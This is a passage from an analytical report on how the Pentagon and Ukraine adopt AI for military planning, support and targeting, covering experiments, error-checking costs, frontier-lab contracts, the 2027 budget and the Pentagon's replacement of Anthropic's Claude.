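Some officials say GenAI.mil lacks features that make similar models productive elsewhere. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official described paying for Claude at home and doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, the interface through which other programs call a model. The official also couldn't build agents with it or use it inside an email inbox.

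The complaint about agents is puzzling, because Harper reports that the workforce had built 100,000 of them by April. The official may not have had access to that feature, or the two sides may mean different things by "agent". A chatbot with saved instructions is much less useful than a program that can open files and send messages.

The twelvefold difference is one anonymous person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different connections. But the person complained mainly about the connections. If that complaint is typical, the Pentagon could gain more by linking an existing model to its files and email than by buying a slightly better one. Good access to an army's own data would then matter more for staff work than having the most advanced model.

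The Pentagon has begun to send people to do the linking. Collins describes a task force that places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that embedded specialists built dozens of prototypes during the war with Iran at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies. This shows that such tools can now be built quickly, but not how many of them the operators kept using.

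Computing capacity is another limit. Stanley, the official responsible for the Pentagon's AI, said in September that companies were putting AI into everything and that this scared him, "mainly because of capacity". He wants to reduce running costs by matching the size of the model to the job, which seems to rule out using the most capable models for simple tasks such as travel forms.

### Delta's help desk

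Ukraine has put an AI assistant into Delta that helps people use the system but doesn't advise them on the war. A soldier can ask it how to build a route on the map and get instructions with pictures. It draws only on designated documents about Delta, and during testing it passed difficult questions to the responsible teams. The ministry doesn't say which model it runs on.

This is one of the few military assistants with published results. It handles about a quarter of the questions users submit through Delta's web widget, and support requests through that channel have fallen by about 27 percent. The ministry says waiting times have fallen by a factor of 30.

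The 30-fold drop in waiting time is possible even though requests fell by only about a quarter. When a support team is busy almost all the time, each new request waits behind a long line, and a modest drop in demand makes the line nearly disappear. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, a 27 percent drop in requests cuts waiting 30-fold if the team was previously busy about 99 percent of the time. The ministry may also have averaged in the assistant's instant replies, but those alone could not shorten the average wait that much.

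The assistant probably succeeded largely because its job is narrow. The answers are in a manual, a wrong one wastes a few minutes, and the user finds out almost at once whether it worked, none of which is true of an intelligence summary.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

A course of action is a proposed plan, and staffs usually prepare several so that a commander can compare them. For an airstrike, a plan might specify which aircraft attack, with which weapons and from which direction, and which jammers and tankers support them.

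The US Air Force has tested software for this work in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Companies get about two weeks to build or adapt tools at a site in Las Vegas. Military operators then work on invented battle problems with and without the tools.

| Experiment | People alone | Software | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, summer 2025 | – | 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
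| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people; one tool's options were 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% usable, best tool 97% |
| MASH, a follow-on, May 2026 | – | Faster, no figure given | – |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software in DASH 2 produced options 400 times faster than people. But Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, said not all of the options were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and catching them takes expertise. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the DASH series' output as sometimes nonsensical and in need of supervision.

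The Air Force itself reports that the software matched human accuracy. This can be true even if many of the software's options were bad, because people under time pressure produce bad options too. In DASH 3, more than half of the people's options were unusable.

The most impressive result comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article. It compares the best of several tools, at 97 percent, with people in general, at 48 percent, and doesn't give the other tools' scores. A fairer comparison would put the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the average team.

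The test was also hard on the human participants. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the organizers deliberately gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot or misremembered the material under stress, while the best software retained all of it.

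The company behind the winning tool had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The time of under a minute doesn't include that work. In a war the data would keep changing, so somebody would have to keep preparing it. Organizers also added the effects of weather by hand, because the simulation couldn't include them properly.

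These are good reasons to expect a smaller gap in real operations, but not to expect none, since wars do produce unfamiliar problems, tired staffs and long documents. Software that can supply every missile's range would be useful even if it only matched experienced planners.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, told Breaking Defense that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that units can carry out. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and cutting this step to one minute would save about 7 percent of that time. The steps surely differ in length, but automating this one could make planning twice as fast only if it took at least half the total time. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

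It is also unclear how much of this work language models did. The Air Force hasn't named the companies, though Ohlund's warning that such models may not know military jargon suggests that some tools used them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. That rate looks more like the output of a search program trying combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes than that of a chatbot writing plans in prose.

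Language models tested alone, as in WARBENCH, have done less well than the DASH tools. Those tools had clean data and a fixed set of options, which may explain much of the difference. A language model could still be valuable in such a tool by turning a commander's written intent into constraints for the search program.

The 2026 experiments have produced less information. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying in July that analysis was continuing and initial trends showed a significant acceleration. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes an experiment in which software measured operators' performance first without the companies' tools and then with them. This is the right design for finding out what a tool adds, but the article gives none of the measurements.

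### Thunderforge, Marichka and PRISMA

The Pentagon's Thunderforge project takes planning tools from the laboratory to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. Its contractor, Scale AI, says in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, that AI agents cut planning time by 36 percent.

The advertisement gives no method or baseline for the 36 percent cut in planning time, so it is weak evidence, but the size is believable. The cut would make planning about 1.6 times as fast, as would happen if agents did a little over a third of the work instantly and people did the rest as before. A 400-fold gain in one step is consistent with a 1.6-fold gain in the whole job.

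*Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reports that Ukraine also uses AI to help plan combat operations. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defense ministry's AI center, wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command, but this is still a goal. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia in three to five years.

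Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, reports that Ukraine developed Marichka, one of its newer tools, in-house to reduce battle planning to minutes. That speed wouldn't show whether Marichka contains a language model, because a program that matches units to tasks could also finish in minutes, as could a template that fills itself in from Delta. Until Ukraine describes how Marichka works, it can't be counted as evidence for either general-purpose models or narrow military AI.

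More information is available about PRISMA, which Ukrainian military intelligence uses for long-range drone attacks. According to The Insider's *General AI*, it uses data from earlier missions, such as where Russia shot drones down and which areas its radars cover, to look for weak points in the defenses and calculate thousands of alternative routes at a time. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA runs on top of Palantir's Gotham platform, but this is speculation, and the channel has no obvious access to the system.

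Route planning of this kind is a numerical problem. One common approach divides the map into squares and estimates the chance of losing a drone in each. A direct route through 20 squares with a 2 percent risk in each gives the drone a 67 percent chance of arriving. A detour through 25 squares at 1 percent raises this to 78 percent. Software can compare thousands of such routes without processing any text. The Insider mentions language models separately, as part of another Palantir product, and nothing in its description of PRISMA requires one.

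Route planning may also be where AI planning matters most, since the route directly affects how many drones arrive. But both Ukraine and Russia use AI for planning. A senior Ukrainian air defense commander told Reuters in April that he was worried about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks, which could significantly shorten its preparations for each one.

### What checking costs

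Language models can produce false information worded as confidently as true information. Ohlund said his team saw no such hallucinations in DASH 3, partly because of how developers had designed the tools. Even so, 3 percent of the best tool's options weren't usable. A plan with no invented facts can still be unusable, for example because it sends an aircraft farther than its fuel allows.

Recent error rates for military text work are scarce, and the available ones soon go out of date. GPT-5 had an 8 percent error rate on SALUTE's multiple-choice test, but that figure is mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the model several times. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to score than summaries, which can omit the most important point even when every sentence is correct.

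When a tool is right 97 percent of the time, a reviewer sees about 32 good plans for every bad one, so someone who approves everything will look almost as reliable as someone who checks, and will finish much sooner. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was skeptical of the tools at first but came to trust them, although she said some of their output was only "about 80% solutions". That attitude is sensible if users keep looking for the other 20 percent. The published accounts don't report how many bad options the operators caught.

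In DASH 3, the best tool alone scored far better than the people did. If those scores carried over to real operations, that would be an argument for skipping the human review, but only when the tool's data covered the situation. People are more likely to notice something the data didn't cover, such as a change in the weather, provided they haven't got used to approving the tool's output without checking it.

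Careful checking can use up all the time the software saves. In DASH 2, people needed 5.3 minutes to write each option. If 70 percent of a tool's options are valid and checking one takes c minutes, a planner needs c/0.7 minutes on average to obtain a valid one. The software then saves time only if a check takes less than 3.7 minutes. At 97 percent validity, the limit rises to 5.2 minutes.

This assumes that people's plans need no checking. If they need the same check and are valid no more often than the software's, the software always saves time because it writes faster. The time saved therefore depends on whether commanders already review their staff's plans as closely as they would review a machine's.

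Extra options can make matters worse. A DASH 2 tool produced 6,000 solutions in an hour, and a person would need 100 hours to spend one minute on each. The software therefore has to rank its own output, and the commander sees only the top few solutions, so the ranking matters more than the number of options.

Written reports are different, because a person who writes one has already read the evidence. In another invented example, an analyst needs two hours to write a report with 20 factual claims, and a model drafts it in five minutes. One draft in five needs repairs, which take half an hour, so repairs add an average of six minutes per draft.

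| Time to check each claim | Total time with the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31 minutes | 89 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 71 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 131 minutes | 11 minutes lost |

The model saves time if checking each claim takes less than about five and a half minutes. A tool that links each claim to its source passage could cut that check to a minute, while a faster model could save at most the five minutes spent drafting. For this job, an army should probably prioritize the links over a faster model.

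Checking a machine translation of an intercepted call takes a linguist nearly as long as translating it from scratch, because the linguist has to listen to the original. Most of the time saved therefore comes from calls that nobody checks, and an army has to decide which calls it can risk mistranslating.

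## What the Pentagon's contracts with frontier laboratories bought

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would supply Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies. In December OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership on drone defense, in which OpenAI's models would help operators combine sensor data and quickly judge whether an approaching aircraft was a threat. These deals were between companies, none of which published a price. Anduril won a $100 million defense contract that December, according to Newsio (2025), but that figure doesn't show what the Pentagon paid for OpenAI's models.

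The Pentagon signed its own agreements with four laboratories in the summer of 2025, through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

| Date | Parties | Ceiling | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon | None published | Supply Claude to defense and intelligence agencies |
| December 2024 | OpenAI, Anduril | None published | Improve defenses against drones |
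| June 16, 2025 | OpenAI, Pentagon | $200 million | Prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" |
| July 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the Pentagon | $200 million each | The same |

The Pentagon made OpenAI's award in June, according to the official notice in the Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). Some accounts date all four agreements to July, probably because a July 14 announcement by CDAO (2025) presented the three new awards and named OpenAI alongside them.

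The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC. The announcement that day named only four laboratories, including xAI, and the other three have their own notices, so xAI must have signed through AIQ Phase.

"Enterprise" here means the department's internal business, such as personnel and purchasing. The CDAO said the laboratories would develop "agentic AI workflows", or work done by AI agents. Albon (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the office didn't specify the missions.

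OpenAI described the agreement in much milder terms than the official notice did, citing better health care for service members and their families, easier ways to look at program and purchasing data, and support for cyber defense. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted the company as saying that every use had to follow its usage policies. The agreement was broad enough to fit both descriptions, and the Pentagon had a reason to emphasize combat while OpenAI had a reason to emphasize administrative work.

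### Two million dollars each

The Pentagon used a prototype other transaction agreement for all four. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this is a legally binding way to pay for research and prototypes without following all the rules of an ordinary contract. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without a new competition, so even a small agreement can be valuable to a company.

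The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under the agreement. The government obligates money when it legally commits to pay it, and spends the money when it pays, which may be months later. At signing, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 to each laboratory, for a total of just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling.

HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a page in a commercial database of government contracts, shows that the commitment to OpenAI rose by only one dollar in the following nine months, to $1,999,999 by March 31, 2026. The end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, the entry for Anthropic, shows only the original commitment, but it was last updated in August 2025.

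The laboratories may have received more than these records show, since classified payments might not appear in them and purchases under other agreements would not. But the records do show that "a $200 million contract" is a misleading description. Fortune (2026) used it when reporting that the Pentagon had canceled Anthropic's agreement, and judged the loss small for a company expecting at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Measured by the money committed at signing, the loss was only about a hundredth of $200 million.

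If an experienced engineer costs $400,000 a year, $2 million pays for five engineers for one year. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a few tasks, but far too little to develop a new frontier model. The laboratories had already developed their frontier models with outside funding.

The Pentagon bought access to frontier models in other ways. The CDAO said in its announcement that staff could already use many of the latest models through an Army workspace and through data platforms, including the Maven Smart System. US Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists a commitment of $3.5 million for that agreement, more than the recorded commitment under OpenAI's $200 million agreement.

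The four agreements, which had high spending ceilings but paid for prototypes, therefore can't explain what Claude did in the Iran campaign. Claude reached Maven through Palantir, under the kind of partnership announced in November 2024, and that deal had no published price.

### Four hundred pages of contract papers

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives the best public account of what the laboratories agreed to do. The news site sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the four agreements and their amendments. The table sorts the work the article describes.

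| Kind of work | What the laboratories agreed to | Detail made public |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Prototypes for "warfighting", automated decisions and autonomous systems; OpenAI engineers placed with military commands | No particular weapon or mission |
| Intelligence | Help with intelligence analysis; briefings from Google on how adversaries use AI | No data sources or results |
| Logistics | Prototypes | No particular task |
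| Office and advisory work | Seminars, simulated crises, advice on AI strategy, forecasts of AI risks | The fullest descriptions |

The papers also mention cybersecurity, which could count as fighting or office work, depending on whether the task is to attack or protect a network.

The agreements may involve more weapons development than the advisory work suggests, because officials are more likely to release a clause about seminars than one about choosing targets. As the project grew, the Pentagon added items to its purchase list and redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

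All four agreements allowed the Pentagon to give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would report on how their models performed and what they expected future models to do. This information may have been worth more to both sides than the $2 million. Few public tests measure language models on military work, so a laboratory with the Pentagon's own test data would know much better what to fix.

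Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. OpenAI's amended agreement of February 27, 2026 supports her point about close cooperation, because it allows the company's engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. But it doesn't show how many engineers did so, or whether they worked on targeting or administrative work.

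The laboratories were also to forecast the risks of coming AI models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that this was a conflict of interest because they would be judging their own products. The Pentagon argues in the papers that these companies know best what is coming next. That justifies asking for their forecasts, but not relying on them without an independent test.

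What the laboratories delivered is less clear. The Intercept writes that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. That can't fully account for Claude, which was already running there through Palantir. The article reports no test results, number of finished prototypes or measure of time saved, so although the papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, they provide almost no evidence of what it gained.

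The redactions also make the four companies hard to compare. OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so the missing section doesn't show that those companies accepted less oversight.

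### The clause about refusals

The Intercept's companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), describes an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, labeled P00003. The amendment requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final agreement contains those words. OpenAI says the department proposed them in a draft and removed them after OpenAI rejected them. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not the final version. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government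 agreed to some version of P00003 on February 6.

Publishing the signed text would settle the dispute, but neither side had done so when the article appeared on September 8. The version signed on February 27 keeps the heading about mission models, but the text below it is redacted. The public can't check OpenAI's denial yet, but it is probably true, because it is specific and a false one would be risky while the lawsuit continues. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

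OpenAI's account still confirms that the Pentagon asked for such a model. The request makes sense, because the ordinary version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. A narrow military system such as a vehicle detector marks vehicles for any user, but an army that wants to use a commercial language model for targeting has to change the model or negotiate with its developer about what it will do.

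### Drones and data centers in the 2027 budget

The best-known contract for comparison is Palantir's for the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon set its ceiling at $480 million in 2024 and raised it by $795 million in 2025, to about $1.3 billion over five years. The four laboratories' agreements have a lower combined ceiling of $800 million, but they last only two years, so the yearly ceiling is $400 million, compared with about $255 million for Maven. These ceilings don't show what the Pentagon spent, and Maven's budget is classified, according to Kraus. Maven also includes language models, so not all of its contract counts as spending on narrow AI.

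The 2027 budget request involves far larger sums. Kraus reports $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Pentagon's papers largely confirm these figures but also show that the labels are misleading.

Computing would take up 79 percent of the $58.5 billion, although the budget line sounds like software for commanders. MeriTalk reports that the total includes $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" and also supports Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors with weapons across the services. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the same $46 billion as AI infrastructure. That money would pay for government-owned computing systems, regional data centers near military commands and smaller computers in containers that can travel with troops.

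The second sum is the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" request. The table lists its five parts, then the three AI requests in the same section of the Pentagon's paper.

| Request | Billions of dollars | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 16.9 | Unmanned systems for air, land and sea |
| Defense against drones | 14.4 | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
| Supply under attack | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms |
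| Software for cooperating drones | 4.5 | Control software, interfaces and testing |
| People and training | 4.3 | Operators, planners and exercises |
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centers and mobile computers |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| "Pace-setting" AI projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

Only about 8 percent of the drone request is specifically for software that lets drones work together. Some of the drones and interceptors would contain narrow AI, and others would depend on a human pilot with a radio link. The containers and leased sites have no AI.

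The drone figure also excludes $20.6 billion in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including an unmanned aircraft that refuels others in flight. Adding this brings the total to more than $74 billion.

All of these sums are requests. Nearly all the drone money and all of the $46 billion depend on Congress passing a separate budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) notes that Congress used this method in 2025 to provide about $152 billion for defense, so the plan is plausible. But Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials they should put priority needs in the regular budget or an emergency request.

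By September 3, Congress had passed neither of the two annual defense bills. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $55 billion on its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but the House Appropriations Committee's version would give the group $1 billion, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If Congress approved no other money for the group, it would get less than 2 percent of the planned amount.

### Does a small bill mean little value?

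The Pentagon's spending can be read as a sign that its officials, who can see classified results that outsiders can't, value drones for winning battles and chatbots for help with paperwork. In the detailed budget request they published on April 21, 2026, about two weeks after the 38-day air campaign against Iran, they asked for $53.6 billion for drones and the systems around them. A year earlier they had committed $2 million to each frontier laboratory.

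The $46 billion for computing weakens that argument. The Pentagon's paper doesn't specify which models the data centers would run, but large language models need far more computing power than vehicle detectors, so much of the capacity would probably serve general-purpose AI. If so, officials may be planning to spend almost as much on general-purpose AI as on drones, with most of the money going to data centers instead of laboratories. But the $46 billion reflects hopes for future uses and is weak evidence of what the models have already achieved.

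The other reading is that software is cheap and hardware is expensive. A laboratory spends billions to develop a model and can then sell it to one more customer at little extra cost. Laboratories have also discounted heavily to win government users. In August 2025 the federal purchasing agency, the GSA, offered ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA 2025), and in September it announced Grok at 42 cents (GSA 2025). A year later OpenAI cut its license fee for governments from $15 per user per month to nothing and halved the price of usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026).

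At the normal price of $15 a month, licenses for all three million Pentagon personnel would cost $540 million a year, about 1 percent of the drone request. Heavy use in wartime needn't cost much either. Maven's users processed about 20 billion tokens on the busiest day of the Iran campaign, which would have cost $200,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Running the language models at that rate for all 38 days of the campaign would have cost $7.6 million. The 2027 request includes $1.8 billion for 685 Tomahawk cruise missiles, or about $2.6 million each, so the same money would buy about three.

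The real price on secret networks may be several times higher, but even a tenfold increase wouldn't change the conclusion that the same small bill could have bought a large military benefit or almost none.

Low software prices make it harder to use the budget as evidence for narrow AI too. Most of a drone's price is for its frame, motors, battery and explosive, even when it has a guidance module. Comparing $53.6 billion for drones with $800 million for laboratories therefore mainly compares hardware with software. The drone figure is also a request for a plan covering several years, while the laboratory figure is a ceiling on two-year agreements. The drone request is 67 times the four laboratories' combined ceiling and about 6,700 times the money committed to them at signing, so the ratio depends heavily on which laboratory figure is used.

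A fairer comparison would cover the price of drone software, the price of access to language models, and what each added in battle. The closest figure in the budget is the $4.5 billion for cooperating drones, and the budget does not list what the Pentagon pays for frontier models across all its platforms. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, calls AI contracts a "sliver" of military spending, though a fast-growing one. She also warns that this year's defense bill would reduce the cost information that companies must give the Pentagon, which may make total spending on frontier models harder to find.

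The laboratories charged almost nothing for their models, so the low price is better explained by cheap software than by low value. The spending figures are therefore weak evidence about which kind of AI helped more. An armed force seems to be limited more by its supply of drones, interceptors and computers than by the price of a model, and the figures are better evidence for that.

### The demonstrations due in July

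The Government Contractor (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January 2026, names seven "Pace-Setting Projects" meant to show that the department can develop and deploy AI quickly. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules that are not required by law, and it requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

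The 30-day rule is better evidence than the contract ceilings that officials value frontier models, because an organization satisfied with last year's model would have no reason to hurry. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that officials are hurrying toward the wrong goal, because an armed force gains more from using a capability widely than from having the most advanced version first. They also warn that operators will stop trusting models whose weaknesses nobody has had time to test. The error rates they cite come from older models, but their complaint about testing doesn't depend on those numbers. A presidential memorandum in June again called for reliable AI and deployment within a month, but it neither named an office to check reliability nor funded the work.

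Inside Government Contracts (2026) reports that, under the strategy, new contracts are also to permit "any lawful use" of AI systems, without limits set by a company's own policies. OpenAI's June 2025 agreement had been subject to such policies. The new position led to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

The department set a July 2026 deadline for the projects' first demonstrations. These could have provided evidence, missing from the contract papers, of a system doing a military job in near-real conditions. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and, as of August 18, had not commented on the projects' status.

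A delay of a few weeks is common in military projects and doesn't mean the technology failed. The silence is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the projects are late, secret or in trouble. The Pentagon had asked Congress for another $500 million for the projects in April, three months before it was supposed to show that any of them worked.

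## What happened when one frontier model was replaced by others

In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the US military's classified systems. By mid-October, the Pentagon had stopped using it, according to Palantir's technology chief. Armies usually replace software only when it has disappointed them or something better has arrived, but the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out over contract terms rather than Claude's performance. The removal is therefore a useful test of how much one laboratory's model mattered.

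### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

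Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The department answered that no company should have a veto over lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an operation. But the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

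On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened to declare it a supply chain risk if it refused. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the opposite possibility of treating Claude as essential and using a law that could compel Anthropic to provide it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two different laws.

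Two courts have since disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but confirmed that the department may choose any AI vendor. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25, by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's court case database listed as open in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

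The government isn't united on the Anthropic ban. On September 3, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

### Months for Maven, hours for a personnel office

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump orders agencies to drop Anthropic and gives the military six months |
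| February 28 | The bombing of Iran begins |
| March 5 | The Pentagon tells its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| Early April | The 38-day air campaign ends |
| June 8 | A news report describes tests of replacement models |
| September 1 | The 180 days run out |
| September 10 | Michael says about 90 percent of the work has moved |
| October 14 | A news report quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that the Pentagon no longer uses Anthropic's models |

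The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The military took much longer, probably because it used Claude inside other companies' products. Engineers had to make each product work with a new model, and the Pentagon tests every model before approving it for operations. How long a switch takes therefore depends on how deeply a model is built into other software as well as on how good it is.

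Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. In September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that all Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. If "months" means at least two, Maven had switched by about July 10, within 19 weeks of Trump's order.

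The rest was running about a month late. The delay may not have been technical, since a court had suspended Hegseth's order and one of the designations in late March. Michael also didn't say whether the 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks. The last tenth could be a few forgotten programs or the ones that were hardest to change.

*Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later told CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. This fits Michael's schedule, but neither man is a neutral witness. Sankar's company sells Maven, and Michael wrote the four-page memo that the department used to justify the designation, so both would find it awkward to admit that the switch had hampered the military at all.

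Claude may also still contribute to military systems indirectly. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, government lawyers said the designation at issue in the San Francisco case would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. A program that Claude helped write could therefore run on a network from which the department had removed Claude.

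### Newer ChatGPT and faster Grok

Michael said the switch had "been great" and that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He cited no survey or test. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Both statements could be true, because users who were happy with Claude in January could have preferred a newer model in August.

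Maven's users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude that was several months old, because the department had little reason to install new versions of Claude after February. They may have preferred ChatGPT partly because it was newer. A fair test would have the same people use each laboratory's current model on the same tasks, without knowing which was which.

Grok's speed matters more for some jobs than for others. Getting each answer seven seconds sooner would save 35 minutes on a task that requires an AI agent to call the model 300 times, but it makes little difference to an analyst who takes five minutes to check an answer.

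Michael also admitted that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever supplied it, because the leading laboratory changes every month and "maybe every week". If he is right, no laboratory can give an army a lasting advantage over another army that can buy from that laboratory's competitors. But he also said that troops would be worse off with a model that had fallen behind the frontier, so he was arguing for having several frontier models.

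### Losing one model or losing all of them

When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it lost only whatever advantage Claude had over the models that took over. That loss doesn't measure the value of language models as a class, which is the difference between having one and having none. The table starts from Manson's figures for Maven of 5,000 targets a day with language models and 1,000 without them. All the other numbers are invented.

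| Case | With Claude | With a rival model | With no language model | Lost by switching | Lost by having none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models matter and rivals are close | 5,000 | 4,750 | 1,000 | 250 | 4,000 |
| Language models matter little | 5,000 | 4,750 | 4,500 | 250 | 500 |
| Language models matter and Claude is far ahead | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Someone who saw only the switch could not tell the first case from the second, because 250 targets a day are lost in both. A smooth replacement is evidence against the third case, in which one laboratory's model is decisive, but not against the idea that language models as a class add a great deal.

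Even the evidence against the third case is limited. Maven probably changed models after the air campaign had ended, when its users had less to do. Commanders might not have noticed if its capacity had then dropped from 5,000 targets a day to 2,000, because 2,000 is almost six times the number US forces struck on an average day in Iran. Stanley's sworn statement that Grok "enabled" strikes on 2,000 targets would be stronger evidence that rival models could do the job in wartime if the dates made more sense.

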